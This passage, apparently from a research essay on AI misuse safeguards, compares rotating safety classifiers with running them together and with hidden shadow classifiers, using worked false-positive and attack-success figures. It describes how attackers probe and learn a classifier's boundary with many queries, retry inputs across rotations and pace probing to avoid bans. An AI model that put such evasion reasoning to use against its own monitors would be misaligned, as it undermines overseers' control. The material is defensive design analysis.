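if their mistakes are independent. With a correlation of 0.3 and the more realistic pattern of errors described earlier, in which a few borderline requests are at risk from every classifier, it is about 0.23%.

Even 0.6% is a small burden for most people, but some users face a much higher rate than this average. If all the blocks fell on the 1% of harmless requests that most resemble dangerous ones, each of those requests would have a 5% chance of being blocked by any one classifier and a 46% chance of being blocked by at least one of 12 independent classifiers.

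*Constitutional Classifiers++* contains a small example of this uneven effect. It compares a probe with two text classifiers, all set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. If a company rotated between a probe and a text classifier with equal overall refusal rates, scientists would still get worse service in the months when the probe was running.

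### Running both classifiers

A company with two classifiers could run both on every request and block any that either one flags. If each has a false positive rate of 0.05%, the share of harmless requests blocked would range from 0.05%, if both wrongly flag the same requests, to 0.10%, if they never do. Rotating between them keeps the average false positive rate at 0.05% and requires running only one classifier at a time.

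The table compares these options for a million harmless requests and 1,000 attack inputs. It assumes that each classifier misses 5% of the attack inputs and always gives the same verdict on the same input. It also assumes that the classifiers' errors have a correlation of 0.3 on both kinds of request. The last column counts the attack inputs that would get through at least once if the attacker tried each one against every classifier in use.

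| Arrangement | Harmless requests blocked | Attack inputs allowed on one attempt | Attack inputs allowed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed classifier | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Rotating between two | 500 | 50 | 83 |
| Running both | 850 | 17 | 17 |

Rotation does worst in the last column because an input has to pass only one of the two classifiers, and the attacker can wait until that one is in use. When both run together, the input has to pass both. The difference is smaller if the classifiers make similar mistakes, and it disappears if they are identical.

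Harmless users who can retry benefit from rotation in the same way. At least one classifier blocks 850 harmless requests, but 700 of these would get through under the other, and both classifiers block the remaining 150. Rotating between two classifiers is therefore more lenient than using either one alone for anyone who keeps trying, whether the request is harmless or dangerous.

Running both classifiers blocks more harmless requests in this example, so a fairer test would adjust the thresholds to equalize the false positive rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a test close to this. The researchers used about 7,000 attempts by human testers to get dangerous answers, and set every system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Averaging the scores of the probe and a text classifier stopped far more attacks than either alone. Averaging two text classifiers helped only modestly, because their scores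 were more closely correlated.

On a fixed collection of attacks like this, rotating between two classifiers can only achieve a success rate between their individual rates. Combining the probe and text classifier beat both, with no increase in refusals on WildChat. The researchers chose the weights using the same attacks they tested on, which may slightly exaggerate the gain, though equal weights did almost as well.

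The extra computation would also be small. In Anthropic's two-stage design, the text classifier accounts for nearly all of the safeguards' computation but examines only about 5.5% of traffic. Adding another classifier of the same size at the second stage would take roughly another 1% of the computation needed to run the model.

Rotation is meant to hinder attackers who adapt, and a fixed collection of attacks can't test whether it does. Two classifiers that always run together still have one fixed boundary, which a patient attacker can learn. A company could run both and replace one from time to time, so that attacks would always have to pass two classifiers and the boundary would still change. Anthropic compared choosing a classifier at random with using a single fixed one, so its preliminary finding doesn't show whether random choice is better than running both.

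### When one success is enough

Rotation can also give an attacker more chances. Suppose that an attack input has an independent 5% chance of passing each new classifier. With one fixed classifier, that chance stays at 5% however long the attacker waits. With 12 classifiers over a year, the chance of passing at least one is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

If the classifiers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, following the same pattern as before, the chance is about 21%, still four times as high as with a fixed classifier. An attacker with ten unrelated inputs would have a 40% chance of getting at least one past a fixed classifier, and a 99.8% chance of getting at least one past any of 12 independent classifiers.

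This matters if one answer, such as working attack code, is enough to do harm. Rotation is more useful against an attacker who needs help repeatedly. An input that passes this month's classifier has a 5% chance of passing next month's and a 0.25% chance of passing both of the next two, so someone who needs reliable help with many steps over several months would have to keep finding new inputs that pass.

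Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop attackers who need help repeatedly, so its bounty programs test whether one technique works on eight or ten different questions. Cyber misuse may be different, since a single vulnerability can be enough to cause harm.

The 46% figure also holds only if the attacker can fail many times without consequences. On average, the input would fail on more than 11 of the 12 classifiers, and each failure could raise a flag. If the company suspended the account after the first few flags, the attacker would lose most of the extra chances.

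### Batch-level monitoring and account bans

UK AISI recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests rather than judging each one alone, because better classifiers alone may not stop automated probing. Its test accounts were exempt from bans, but it expects that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed countermeasures to this attack.

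Rotation could make such monitoring more effective by forcing attackers to probe again. Suppose an attacker needs 600,000 queries to learn one classifier. If the classifier is fixed, the attacker can spread them over a year, at about 1,600 a day. If the company changes the classifier every month and little of the attacker's knowledge carries over, the attacker has to send 20,000 a day to finish in time, and then start again. Faster probing is easier to notice, and each new round produces more flags. Bans also add a serious penalty for each failed attempt, a protection that power grids have but misuse classifiers normally lack.

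Changing the classifier also gives the company a new signal, because it can keep the retired classifier running in the background and record every request that the old one would have allowed but the new one blocks. An attacker who has tuned inputs to the old classifier will produce many such requests. If each of those inputs has a 5% chance of passing the new classifier, then on average 19 out of 20 will be recorded.

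Ordinary users will rarely appear on the list. With a false positive rate of 0.05% and a correlation of 0.3, about 0.035% of harmless requests would pass the old classifier and fail the new one. A person who sends 1,000 unrelated harmless requests would have 0.35 of them on the list on average. A rule that flagged accounts with at least five listed requests would catch the attacker and wrongly flag about 33 of every million ordinary accounts that sent 1,000 unrelated requests.

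The rule works much worse for people who regularly send borderline requests. If each classifier blocks 5% of a security researcher's harmless requests, about 33 out of 1,000 would appear on the list, more than the attacker's 19. An automatic ban would then remove the people whom false positives already affect most, and losing an account is far worse than having one request refused. The company would need a person to review these accounts, and could exempt researchers it has already verified.

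A company can get much of this signal without rotating. Anthropic's shadow deployment shows that a company can run an extra classifier on live traffic without acting on its verdicts. A second classifier kept permanently in the background could reveal inputs tuned to the deployed one without changing users' results. Attackers couldn't tune inputs to the hidden classifier directly because they would never see its verdicts. Sethi and colleagues similarly proposed keeping some features in reserve when detecting spam.

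The hidden classifier would detect a successful attack only after the model had answered, unless the company acted on its results immediately. Rotation would block some of those inputs before the model answered, but it would also let the attacker start learning the new classifier. A company could combine the two by keeping a replacement hidden and deploying it only once monitoring showed that someone had learned the current classifier. Harmless users would face fewer changes than under a monthly schedule, but the first successful requests would still get through.
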